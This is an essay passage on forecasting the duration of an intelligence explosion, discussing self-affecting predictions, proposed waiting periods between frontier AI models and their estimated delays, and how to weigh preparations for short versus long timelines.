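Popper, who argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, also pointed out that a prediction can affect the event it predicts, which he called the Oedipus effect. In the Greek legend, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father, so the two later meet as strangers and fight. A prediction can also defeat itself. If everyone believes that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, people will sell on the third day, and prices will fall early.

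In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to slow it down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on reducing the risks needed time to keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

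Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster from building AI depends on what people choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. How long an intelligence explosion would take also depends on people's choices. He proposes a law that would make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

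Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Because the second delay is longer than the first, the wait would lengthen the explosion as well as postpone it, by very roughly one and a half to three months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this.

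In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates a longer total delay from the 14-day wait. He assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days if no progress happens during them. But older models could continue the research while the new one waits, so the true delay would probably be shorter. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

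A waiting period also sets a minimum generation time. If it applied to every improvement, it would rule out a finite-time singularity. A new discovery might remove the need for a long training run, but not the waiting period. But the rule Amodei proposes covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might get around it with many small improvements. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that by December there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

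Forecasting a short intelligence explosion could also make it shorter, if companies or countries race because they expect the winner to gain a decisive lead. Amodei supports slowing down but not stopping, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

When a forecast affects what people do, any single number a forecaster publishes may turn out to be wrong. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take 12 months without intervention, but a government would delay it by another 12 months if it expected the explosion to take less than 18. If the forecaster publishes "12 months", the government intervenes and the explosion takes 24. If the forecaster publishes "24 months", the government does nothing and the explosion takes 12. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing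 both durations, 12 months if the government does nothing and 24 if it intervenes. Combining them into a single probability distribution also requires a political forecast of how likely the government is to intervene.

### Preparing for short and long durations

Ord warns against two mistakes. A government may choose whichever plausible date it likes best and ignore the others, like a mayor who ignores a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Or it may wait for the uncertainty to disappear, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude responses. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but he said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he can't rule it out within nine months. These warnings are about when such AI will arrive, but they apply equally to how long an intelligence explosion would take.

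A short explosion would leave little time for decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the past century would have gone if events had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Advanced AI could help solve some of the problems an explosion causes, but others may need action beforehand. For example, agreements to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will hold it. Governments can also prepare by removing rules that would stop them from using advanced AI in an emergency, and by helping more officials understand what might happen.

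Different work would be useful if the explosion were long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI automates its own research by 2027. Teaching students or building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Forethought also expects a later explosion to be slower, because if each improvement is harder to make, the explosion both starts later and lasts longer. Preparations for a very short explosion are therefore most urgent now, and plans for ten-year projects should mostly assume a slower one.

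Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it would be too slow should the crucial events happen in 2027, or if it assumes they will happen then and has no fallback.

The main objection to preparing for a short explosion is that people might give up slow but valuable projects, which would be a loss if the explosion turned out to be long. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of its expected value, and an author who abandoned it would probably regret it. Slowing AI down also delays its benefits, such as medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can afford the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but small ones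 can't.

False alarms also do harm, as Alexander describes in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). If something important will happen at an unknown time, a cautious person will warn about it too early, perhaps several times. People then stop listening and are unprepared when it happens. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

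Whether a preparation is worth its cost can depend on the prior. Suppose it costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm if the explosion lasts less than a year, but achieves nothing otherwise. If the chance of such a short explosion is 2 per cent, the expected benefit is $0.4 billion, so the preparation isn't worth it. If the chance is 39 per cent, the expected benefit is $7.8 billion, so it is. If the harm prevented is $60 billion, the preparation is worth it under either prior, and we don't need to know which is right. Cheap measures against very large harms are therefore easy to justify, as are measures that would be useful however long the explosion lasts.

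Expensive measures that take a long time to arrange are the hardest to decide on. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If a government waits for clear evidence that the explosion will be short, it may have no time left to negotiate an agreement. But slowing development now may mean giving up years of benefits to guard against a short explosion that was never going to happen.
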